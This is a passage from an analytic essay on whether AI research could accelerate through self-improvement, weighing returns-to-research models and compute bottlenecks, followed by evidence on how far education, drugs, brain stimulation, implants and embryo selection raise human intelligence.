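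One of these is variety. The agents in a large group usually have the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. As evidence, the article describes a test in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished conference papers. They managed the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again.

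This bears on an advantage Yudkowsky claimed for machines. MIRI's reply argues that human brains combine very badly, citing a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. Copies of an AI can exchange information much faster than those players could. But exchanging information doesn't remove a blind spot that all the copies share, and a thousand people probably don't all share one. Salvaggio calls the need for diversity difficult to meet but doesn't call it impossible.

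Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" even where humans still do almost all the work. By that standard, an AI company, counting its staff, chips and data, is already improving itself, and Engelbart's laboratory did the same. Whether a system improves "itself" therefore matters less than which parts of the process people still do and how much those parts slow the rest.

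### The part that culture left alone

One reply to all these critics doesn't depend on Go or economic growth. Engelbart could redesign the language, tools, methods and training in his system, but he had to take the human being as given. Yudkowsky made this point when he compared people to an investor who spends the interest. In AI research, by contrast, the model that proposes the next change is also one of the things being changed.

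Hanson's comparison with firms has the same problem. The listing for *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) gives his argument that firms are already "superintelligences" and improve only slowly. A firm can hire better people and reorganise them, but it can't make all its employees cleverer overnight with a software update.

Learning to read or calculate alters the brain, so culture does change the thinker to some extent. But every child has to learn these skills anew, and learning them does not change the brain's inherited design. In *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2002), Engelbart used his favourite comparison, likening computers to shovels and bulldozers, which extend a person's ability to dig but do not dig by themselves. This only partly fits an AI agent that chooses an experiment and runs it, because the agent does some of the work that a person would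 otherwise do.

Culture already had one feedback loop, and a thinker that can itself be changed adds a second. How much the second loop helps depends on how much of a bottleneck thinking is in the research. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for training runs, a smarter model will help mainly by choosing better runs.

Yudkowsky's side therefore has to show that a newer model finds bigger improvements than an older one when both have the same starting system, tools and computing budget. The model built with those improvements then has to beat its predecessor in the same test. Rapid progress at AI companies isn't enough, because larger budgets and better tools would also produce it.

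To make their case, Chollet and Hanson need to identify something outside the model that keeps limiting progress as models get better, such as experiments that nobody can shorten or knowledge scattered among thousands of firms. Showing that bottlenecks exist isn't enough, because people often find ways around them. If Chollet and Hanson are right, replacing only the model with a much better one should barely speed up the research.

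## The case that machine gains will shrink as they accumulate

A better AI model could speed up AI research a good deal, but the process could still slow down over time, because each improvement uses up an idea and the ideas that remain may be harder to find. On this view, machines can improve other machines, perhaps better than people can, but each gain takes more work than the last.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a deep pond and keeping the catch. The first fish live in the shallows and are easy to fool. After a while only deeper, warier fish remain, and catching one takes days instead of minutes.

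Research has become less productive in several fields. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The best-known case is computer chips, described in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but Thorstad reports that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research by the end of that period as at the start.

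Thorstad allows that AI researchers might avoid diminishing returns in one respect. Human researchers have more and more to learn before they reach the edge of their field, and AI systems are good at holding large amounts of knowledge. But discoveries get harder mainly because any sensible researcher, human or AI, makes the easy ones first.

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to Chalmers's example of Turing, who worked when computing was new and many easy discoveries remained. Thorstad also warns against assuming that fast growth will continue. A 1960 model implied that world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had been.

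Another argument is that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding. This is less persuasive because it depends on the units in which gains are measured. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A feedback loop depends on how much each gain helps with research, which chess ratings don't measure.

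### Harder ideas against more researchers

Progress need not slow as ideas get harder to find, provided research effort grows fast enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI systems contribute as much research as people do, their contribution would grow at least 25-fold a year. More chips would account for a factor of 2.5 and more efficient software for a factor of 10. By comparison, chip research grew less than 25-fold in 43 years. However, the estimate assumes that software keeps improving at its recent pace, which is the point in dispute.

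Economists have a standard model for this race. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of S = c · L^λ · S^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

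Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles efficiency r times, so researchers can estimate r from history.

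The table gives two examples in which λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12 months | 10 months | 8.5 months | 7 months | about 5 years |
| r = 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | about 75 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Even with r at 0.5, progress never stops. The equation in that case is the same square-root equation that weakened Yudkowsky's argument that progress would either fizzle or explode. With r at 2, the doublings get so short that efficiency would become infinite after about six years and three months. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so r must eventually fall.

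For chips, the model gives an r of roughly 5, because research rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. So even in one of the best-documented cases of ideas getting harder to find, returns were far above the level at which a self-improving technology would speed up. Chips were not designing themselves, and a chip with twice the transistors doesn't do twice the research. But the example shows that Thorstad's conclusion can fail even if his premise is true, because how fast ideas get harder to find matters more than whether they do.

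### Estimates from AI's own history

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, but the other two intervals started at 0.73 and 0.38, below the threshold of 1.

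Chan and colleagues calculated what the averages would imply, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. If software efficiency now doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This assumes no other bottleneck. It also depends on a λ above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Models of research usually use a λ below 1. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon it does so also depends on λ. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years and eight months.

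The data have problems that push the estimate of r in both directions. Counting only papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", which were adopted in language models from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count would show effort growing more slowly, which would raise r.

The growth of computing power is a more serious problem, because it may have made some of the software gains possible. The transformer architecture, for instance, helps a great deal in large training runs and only a little in small ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula,

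C = min(A, T) · T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. After that only more chips help, however clever the researchers are. The real relationship is surely milder, but it would make past values of r too high for a future in which AI improves quickly and the supply of chips doesn't.

### When ideas have to wait for chips

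The model so far covers only the thinking part of research, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and experiments need chips. If a company has a hundred times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher can run a hundredth as many experiments. Better thinking can make up for some of this, since a good researcher skips hopeless experiments and learns more from small ones. The more that better thinking can replace experiments, the less the fixed supply of chips will slow research.

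Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well thinking can replace experiments. If σ is above 1, thinking is a good enough substitute for the feedback loop to continue. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments eventually sets a ceiling. At 1 there is no ceiling, but extra thinking does less than it would if the supply of chips grew too. Ho and Whitfill considered this middle case and estimated that about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies goes to computing, so doubling the thinking alone raises total research effort by only 26%. That divides every estimate of r by three, and all their central estimates then fall below 1.

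Progress could become much faster even if there is a ceiling on its speed. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. A decade's worth of progress would then take about four months. The 30-fold speedup follows from the formula if thinking and experiments start with equal weight, since the limit is then 2⁵, or 32.

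*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how the ratio of research computing to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. This gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that thinking and computing are good substitutes. A second analysis counted experiments close in size to the largest training runs instead of raw computing power. It gave a σ of about zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

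Both results come from the same purchases. As a unit of computation got much cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which is what happens when buyers can replace one input with another. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of an experiment on that scale rose faster than wages. Measured that way, companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

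Neither number deserves much confidence. The study has only 27 observations, and it assumes that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite a later estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Whitfill and Wu say their second result could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training computing changed over time.

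Still, the study identifies the question both sides need to answer, which is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, more efficient software doesn't remove the bottleneck, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion, and developers then train larger models, which then need larger experiments. If AI researchers get better than today's developers at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, the need for large experiments will limit progress less.

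### Cleverer researchers and the tasks left to people

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden reached a more favorable estimate of r. They lowered r to allow for the compute bottleneck, then raised it because later AI researchers would be cleverer as well as more numerous. Their estimates of r ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. Ho and Whitfill's threefold reduction does not account for greater cleverness, which helps explain why their analysis puts r below 1 while Davidson and Houlden's median is above it.

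Davidson and Houlden also include an immediate speedup when AI takes over the research, with a median estimate of eightfold. A speedup that large could produce several years of progress in one year, even if r were below 1 and progress then slowed. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they guessed some inputs, especially how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

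More copies and cleverer copies also have different effects when AI can't do every task. By Amdahl's law, if people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, however many AI researchers there are. If a more capable model can do half of the remaining human work, the limit rises to twenty times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a growth model. In this model, better technology increases the research each chip can do and separately shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out the compute bottleneck, so it covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour.

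Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose running cost is the sum of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. The total falls quickly at first, then hardly at all once the other process accounts for most of it. Some improvements also have a low limit. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed, no matter how good the agent rewriting it is.

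In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop had become self-sustaining. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, acceleration can sustain itself only if those points at least double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. They compared this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from a recent model. Models had gained about 16 points over the period, so productivity rose by about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

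The paper describes the fourfold gain as very likely an overestimate, which makes the shortfall larger. But 9% is an average over a period when the benefit per point was probably rising. The result also depends on r. If r is 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold drops to about 8% and the loop would already be sustaining itself. The calculation is therefore some evidence that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but very little evidence that it can't.

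### Where the experts parted

Similar disagreements came up in July 2025, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues describe four pictures of automation that participants had in mind. In one, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. In another, automation grows in the same way, but the research yields too little to keep the process going. In a third, a few tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law.

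In the remaining picture, the "expanding pie", AI takes over some tasks while researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress might be very fast, but people would stay central to it. The equations above don't capture this, because a model with a fixed list of tasks can't represent new kinds of work.

The participants could interpret the same observation in opposite ways. Models at the time were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Some people thought this showed a lack of general intelligence, while others expected better software tools to fix it quickly. When AI automated more research tasks, one side expected this to speed up the automation of the rest. The other side replied that these tasks were the ones that are easy to specify and check, so automating them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems,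 has since measured faster growth in the length of tasks these systems can finish, but that alone doesn't show which side is right.

Workshop participants also disagreed about what would follow if AI came to do all AI research. Some thought such a system would obviously be good at most other things. Others thought it would need costly new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing.

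### Questions that evidence can answer

The advocates of machine redesign, the defenders of human culture and the sceptics about growth disagree on several points that people can test:

- How far can schooling, drugs or genetic selection raise a person's intelligence, and do the gains add up? Chalmers expected a biological core to limit them. Engelbart expected the larger gains to come from tools and methods, which an IQ test mostly leaves out.
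- Can one machine pass a skill to another for much less than the skill cost to learn? Several of the advantages on Sotala's list depend on this. Salvaggio's argument suggests checking whether the copies also share the same blind spots.
- Do automated searches find better designs than people do, and does each find cost more than the last? Thorstad's argument predicts rising costs, whoever does the searching.
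- Which parts of AI research can agents do unaided, and how much do the remaining human tasks slow everything else?
- With the number of chips fixed, how much faster does research go when the researchers become more numerous or more capable? Hanson and Chollet would expect little change from a better model alone, and Yudkowsky a great deal.
- Given the same starting system and budget, does a newer improver produce larger gains than an older one, and does its advantage grow over successive generations? This would test Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Thorstad could accept that newer improvers are better and still deny that they improve fast enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of the work.

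## How much education raises human intelligence

People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, but this doesn't show that school made them more intelligent, because children who score well also tend to stay in school longer. Researchers can't randomly assign children to leave school early, so they look for cases where something other than ability decided how much schooling a child got, or they try to correct for the child's earlier ability.

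Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 28 such studies covering more than 600,000 people. They estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points. The range is wide because the studies used three methods, which produced quite different estimates. They judged education the most reliable and lasting way yet found to raise intelligence.

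| Method | Gain per extra year | Gain after correcting for publication bias | Average age at the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing adults who had the same score as children | 1.2 points | 1.1 points | 63 |
| Using changes in education policy, such as a higher leaving age | 2.1 points | 1.4 points | 48 |
| Using birthday cutoffs for starting school | 5.2 points | 4.2 points | 10 |

Comparing adults who had equal childhood scores can overstate the effect of education, because a childhood test measures ability imperfectly. If two children get the same score and only one goes to university, that one was probably slightly more able already, and the comparison counts this difference as an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this, and for the coarse scoring of the adult test,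 in British data that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had used. It estimated a gain of only 0.4 points from a year of higher education.

A change in the law avoids most of this problem because it applies to pupils of all abilities. But it adds schooling only for those who would otherwise have left school as early as allowed, so the result may not hold for a keen student deciding whether to take another degree.

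The birthday method compares children of almost the same age who fall on either side of the cutoff for starting school, so some have had an extra year of lessons. It gives the largest gains, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether they last into adulthood. Many of the tests also covered what schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on reading, arithmetic and science tests, and 3.8 points on other tests. The lower figure is fairer here, since a test of taught material isn't a held-out task.

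### The Norwegian reform

The best-known study of a change in schooling law is Brinch and Galloway's *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and municipalities made the change in different years. The army tested young men at about 19, so Brinch and Galloway could compare the change in scores in municipalities that had just adopted the reform with the change over the same period in those that had not.

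The reform raised the average score by 0.60 points and average schooling by 0.163 years. The second number is small because most boys already stayed on. If the extra schooling caused the whole gain, the effect of a full year is

0.60 / 0.163 ≈ 3.7 IQ points.

The 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 5.5. As a check, Brinch and Galloway repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened two years earlier or later, and found no significant effect at the false dates.

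The division assumes that the reform worked only by adding time in school, but the reform also introduced a standard academic curriculum. If better lessons helped boys who would have stayed in school anyway, 3.7 is too high for the effect of a year. The 0.60 figure doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is useful because it measures the effect of a national overhaul of schooling on the average young man.

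*Schooling and adult cognitive skills* (Cappellari, Checchi and Ovidi, 2026) extended the approach to reforms in 21 European countries and found that an extra year of schooling raised adults' literacy and numeracy by 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, equivalent to 3 to 4 points on an IQ-style scale. Schools set out to teach literacy and numeracy, so this is stronger evidence that schooling improves useful skills than that it raises general intelligence.

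### General ability or particular skills

Psychologists summarise the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests as a general factor, *g*. If school raises *g*, scores should rise on every test, and most on the tests that depend most on *g*. If school teaches separate skills, only some scores should rise.

*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) used data from 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. Researchers gave them ten different tests at about 70. The paper compared three statistical models. In the first, education affected the later scores only through general intelligence (*g*); in the second, it affected them through *g* and also affected some tests directly; in the third, it affected only individual tests. The third model fitted best. It linked education to seven of the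 ten tests, most strongly to a memory test, but not to three that involve holding and rearranging items in the mind. However, all three models fitted the data well, and the study did not assign people to more or less schooling, so the result favors gains in particular skills but doesn't rule out a general gain.

Swedish conscripts provide a cleaner comparison. Ten extra days of school raised their scores for vocabulary and technical comprehension by about 1% of a standard deviation, which would come to 2.7 IQ points over a 180-day school year. The extra days had no effect on their scores on logic and spatial tests.

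But schooling does seem to improve some abilities that aren't taught as subjects. In the studies of policy changes, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found a gain of about 2.3 points per year of schooling on tests of reasoning, memory and mental speed. *School changes minds* (2026) pooled 12 studies of children aged four to nine and found that an extra year of school improved executive functions, such as resisting impulses or staying focused on a task, by 0.24 standard deviations. The evidence seems to show that school improves a broad set of skills, but not that it improves whatever those skills have in common.

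The effects of schooling are hard to see in brain scans. Britain raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, and Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, compared scans taken decades later of people born just before and just after the cutoff date. They found no difference in brain volume, the thickness or area of the cortex, or the main nerve tracts. Only about 10% of the people in this sample had stayed in school because of the law, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. Scans also can't show individual synapses. Still, the result fits the comparison with machines fairly well, since a year of school may adjust something like a neural network's weights without changing its architecture.

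### Gains that fade

Programmes for very young children can produce larger gains than a year of school, but most of the gain fades. *Changing priorities in the development of cognitive competence and school learning* describes American programmes for poor or at-risk children that had raised IQ by up to 7 or 8 points by their end. Three years later, 1 or 2 points remained.

Gains from such programmes can fade even when they are gains in general ability and not just in test-taking. The psychologist John Protzko reanalysed a randomised trial of 985 children whose programme ran from birth to age three. According to Neuroscience News' *Environmental Intervention Can Temporarily Raise General Intelligence*, the programme raised the general factor of intelligence at three, but Protzko found no effect at five or eight. Such gains disappear mainly because the children who took part decline, not because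 the others catch up. UC Santa Barbara's *Nature Versus Nurture* reports Protzko's interpretation that intelligence adapts to the demands of the environment and falls back when those demands stop.

Fadeout also occurs in measures other than IQ and in children older than toddlers. *Timing Matters* cites a meta-analysis of cognitive and social programmes in which about 45% of the initial effect on cognitive skills remained after six to twelve months, and 18% after one to two years. Hart, Bailey and colleagues, in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, found that larger initial effects persisted less well than smaller ones. Some programmes do affect adult life, but *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* estimates the effect at about 0.04 standard deviations, and it was only weakly related to how much the programme had first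 improved the children's skills.

The gains from ordinary schooling last longer. In the studies that compared people with equal childhood scores, the benefit of an extra year shrank from 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83, but in the studies of policy changes it didn't shrink at all. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that the gains last because education leads people into more demanding work, which keeps their skills in use. Cappellari and colleagues found some support for this, since schooling increased how much people used numeracy, literacy and computing at work, and how much they could learn there. If this is right, part of the apparent lasting effect of school comes from decades of further practice. A trained model keeps its abilities without practice, because its weights stay the same until somebody changes them.

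### The rise and fall of test scores

Average IQ scores across whole populations also rose by about three points per decade over the twentieth century, according to two large meta-analyses cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s.

At three points a decade, scores rise 30 points in a century, so an average person from a hundred years ago would score about 70 by today's standards. That is the traditional threshold for intellectual disability, and half the population of the time cannot plausibly have been intellectually disabled. Much of the rise must therefore be in the particular skills the tests require.

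The proposed causes include more schooling, better nutrition, less lead in the blood, fewer infections, smaller families, new technology and greater familiarity with tests. Researchers can rarely say how much each contributed. In Norway, however, scores rose by about 1.6 points among men born between 1950 and 1958, and Brinch and Galloway attribute over a third of that rise to the school reform.

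Later the Norwegian scores began to fall. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) tested whether this was because the mix of families had changed, for instance because less intelligent parents were having more children. They compared brothers across three decades of conscripts. Brothers have the same parents, so if only the mix of families had changed, a younger brother should on average score about as well as an older one. Instead, the rise, the turning point and the decline all showed up among brothers. Something in the environment had changed, but their analysis can't identify what, as they acknowledge in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*.

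More recent data are mixed. In Germany, *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports falling scores for reasoning with shapes, which had usually shown the largest gains. In Austria, scores kept rising between 2005 and 2018, but *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that results on different tests had become less closely related, so a high score on one became a weaker predictor of high scores on the others. The tests themselves may account for part of the Norwegian decline. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions outdated vocabulary questions and young people's reliance on digital tools for arithmetic.

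The reversal shows that individual test scores can stop rising, or fall, in rich countries where schooling and technology are still advancing. It doesn't refute the view that people improve their intelligence collectively, through culture and tools. A conscript who is poor at mental arithmetic may still solve more real problems than his grandfather did, because he has a computer.

### Brain training and AI tutors

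Brain-training programs exercise memory or attention directly in the hope of improving other mental abilities too. In 2010 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues had 11,430 people train online for six weeks. The participants got better at every task they practised, but not at other tasks, even closely related ones. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled the results of 87 publications on training working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. They found that training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but they found no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group also had something to do.

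AI tutors are more promising, because they try to speed up ordinary learning. But a student using an AI system can do better work without learning anything. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues measured performance and learning separately in a trial published in 2025, with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and some with only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had practised without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

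Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic in an active, well-taught class and another at home with an AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. But they were tested right after each lesson and only on its material, so the results can't show whether the advantage lasted or carried over to physics they hadn't yet studied.

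Neither trial tested intelligence. If tutors like the Harvard one keep their advantage for months and years, they could greatly reduce the time it takes to learn a subject, which matters more to most people than a few IQ points. Engelbart considered the person and the tools together, so by his standard even the Turkish students' better practice scores were a gain while they had the chatbot.

### What limits schooling as a way of raising intelligence

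A pupil spends about 1,000 hours a year in class. At two IQ points a year, that is 500 hours per point, though this measure is a little unfair to schools because those hours are spent teaching subjects such as history and chemistry, and the IQ gain is a by-product. Finding better ways to teach can also be slow. Brinch and Galloway could measure the effect of two more years of school only when the pupils were 19, and finding out whether the effect lasts into middle age takes even longer.

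The largest difference between educating people and improving machines is that people's skills can't be copied directly. A good lesson plan or an AI tutor can spread to a million pupils at almost no cost, but each pupil still has to do the learning, whereas copying a model's weights copies its skills too.

It is also unclear to what extent the gains from each year add up. Twelve years at two points each would make 24 points, and the birthday studies' figure would make more than 60, but nobody has measured either total. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expected each further year to add less, but knew of no rigorous study that had tested this. Later evidence conflicts. Eriksson and colleagues found that the first two years of higher education had a somewhat larger effect than later ones, while Cappellari and colleagues found that completing college raised skills about twice as much as an average additional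 year.

Time would limit the gains from education even if each extra year kept adding two IQ points. Twenty more years would then add 40 points, but the student would be nearly 40 years old before starting work.

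## How much biology can raise human intelligence

The best-established biological gains in intelligence come from preventing harm. Children lose several IQ points if their mothers get too little iodine during pregnancy or if the children themselves grow up with lead in their blood. Preventing these harms helps a great many people, but it doesn't raise the intelligence of a child who already has enough iodine and no lead.

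Raising the intelligence of a healthy, well-fed person is much harder. The table lists the main methods, starting with those that people already use.

| Method | Effect in healthy people | Time to take effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants and modafinil | 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on laboratory tests, until the drug wears off | An hour or two | Prescription drugs |
| Electrical stimulation through the scalp | Nothing reliable from one session; some memory gains in older people from several | Minutes to days | Experimental |
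| Brain implants | No measured gain | Surgery, then weeks of adjustment | Trials in patients |
| Embryo selection | A predicted 2 to 7 IQ points | About 20 years, until the child is an adult | On sale in the United States, against medical advice |
| Embryo editing | No measured gain | About 20 years | Laboratory research, aimed at disease |

### Drugs

Some healthy students and office workers take attention deficit hyperactivity disorder drugs, such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) or amphetamines, or modafinil, which treats sleep disorders. In 2020 the psychologist Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled trials of these drugs in healthy adults. Methylphenidate raised test scores by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1, while dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. A gain of 0.2 would be three points on an IQ scale, but the trials used short tests of memory and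 attention, not IQ tests.

Earlier estimates were sometimes much higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate had an effect of 1.4 standard deviations, compared with the roughly 0.4 that Roberts and colleagues found for recall. The earlier meta-analysis found no significant benefit to attention or planning, according to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*. Although it cited the higher figure, the 2015 review concluded that drugs worked no better than computer training, exercise or sleep.

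*Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* notes that stimulants, like caffeine, help most when people have missed sleep, so they may improve memory only by making people more alert. But *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that the benefit to learning shows up mainly when researchers test recall after a delay, which suggests that the drugs also help the brain store what it has learned.

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems than most drug trials do. Forty adults were asked to choose, from items with different weights and values, the most valuable load a knapsack could carry. Each person did this on four days, at least a week apart, after taking methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo.

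People on the drugs worked harder but less well. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. They were no more likely to find the best load, and the average value of their loads fell slightly. They also began with a more random choice of items, and each change they made added less value. People whose changes were most productive on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and those who had been below average tended to rise above it.

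Extra effort may help more in other tasks. In 2017 the psychiatrist Andreas Franke and colleagues had 39 chess players play 15-minute games against a computer. On methylphenidate or modafinil, the players thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time, so their overall results did not improve. When the researchers excluded those losses, the players did better on the drugs than on a placebo, but this exclusion may overstate the drugs' benefit.

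The gain doesn't build up, whatever its size, because the drug wears off within a day and the next dose starts from the same baseline.

### Electrical stimulation and implants

The simplest form of brain stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. In 2015 Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined. Repeated sessions look more promising for older people. In 2022 Shrey Grover and colleagues stimulated people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day on four consecutive days, and the participants' memory for word lists improved for at least a month. The treatment may have reversed some age-related decline, so we can't assume it would help a healthy 25-year-old.

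Implants have done much more for patients. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues used one with a woman who could no longer speak clearly. It turned her attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The company Neuralink said in September 2025 that 12 people had its implant, which lets paralysed people control a computer by thinking about movement.

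At least one implant has improved memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories. They recorded the activity that accompanied correct answers in a memory test, then stimulated the hippocampus with a similar pattern. The patients' scores rose by about a third. However, epilepsy often damages memory, so this implant too may have restored lost ability rather than raised memory above its normal level.

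Nick Bostrom doubts that brain implants will help healthy people much. According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's guide to *Superintelligence*, he argues that the surgery is risky, that eyes and ears already take in information very well, and that the brain probably has other bottlenecks.

In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate one such bottleneck, the rate at which people express information through behaviour, at about ten bits a second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in many other activities, although the senses take in roughly a billion bits a second. If conscious thought also runs at about ten bits a second, a faster connection to a computer would mostly deliver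 information that the person couldn't use. But the estimate covers only what shows up in behaviour, and the brain may do much more.

An implant couldn't easily copy knowledge from one person to another, either. Bostrom points out that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format for a download.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants:

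score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ.

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries, and each β is the estimated effect of one copy. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people.

If the parents choose the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over choosing at random is

gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2).

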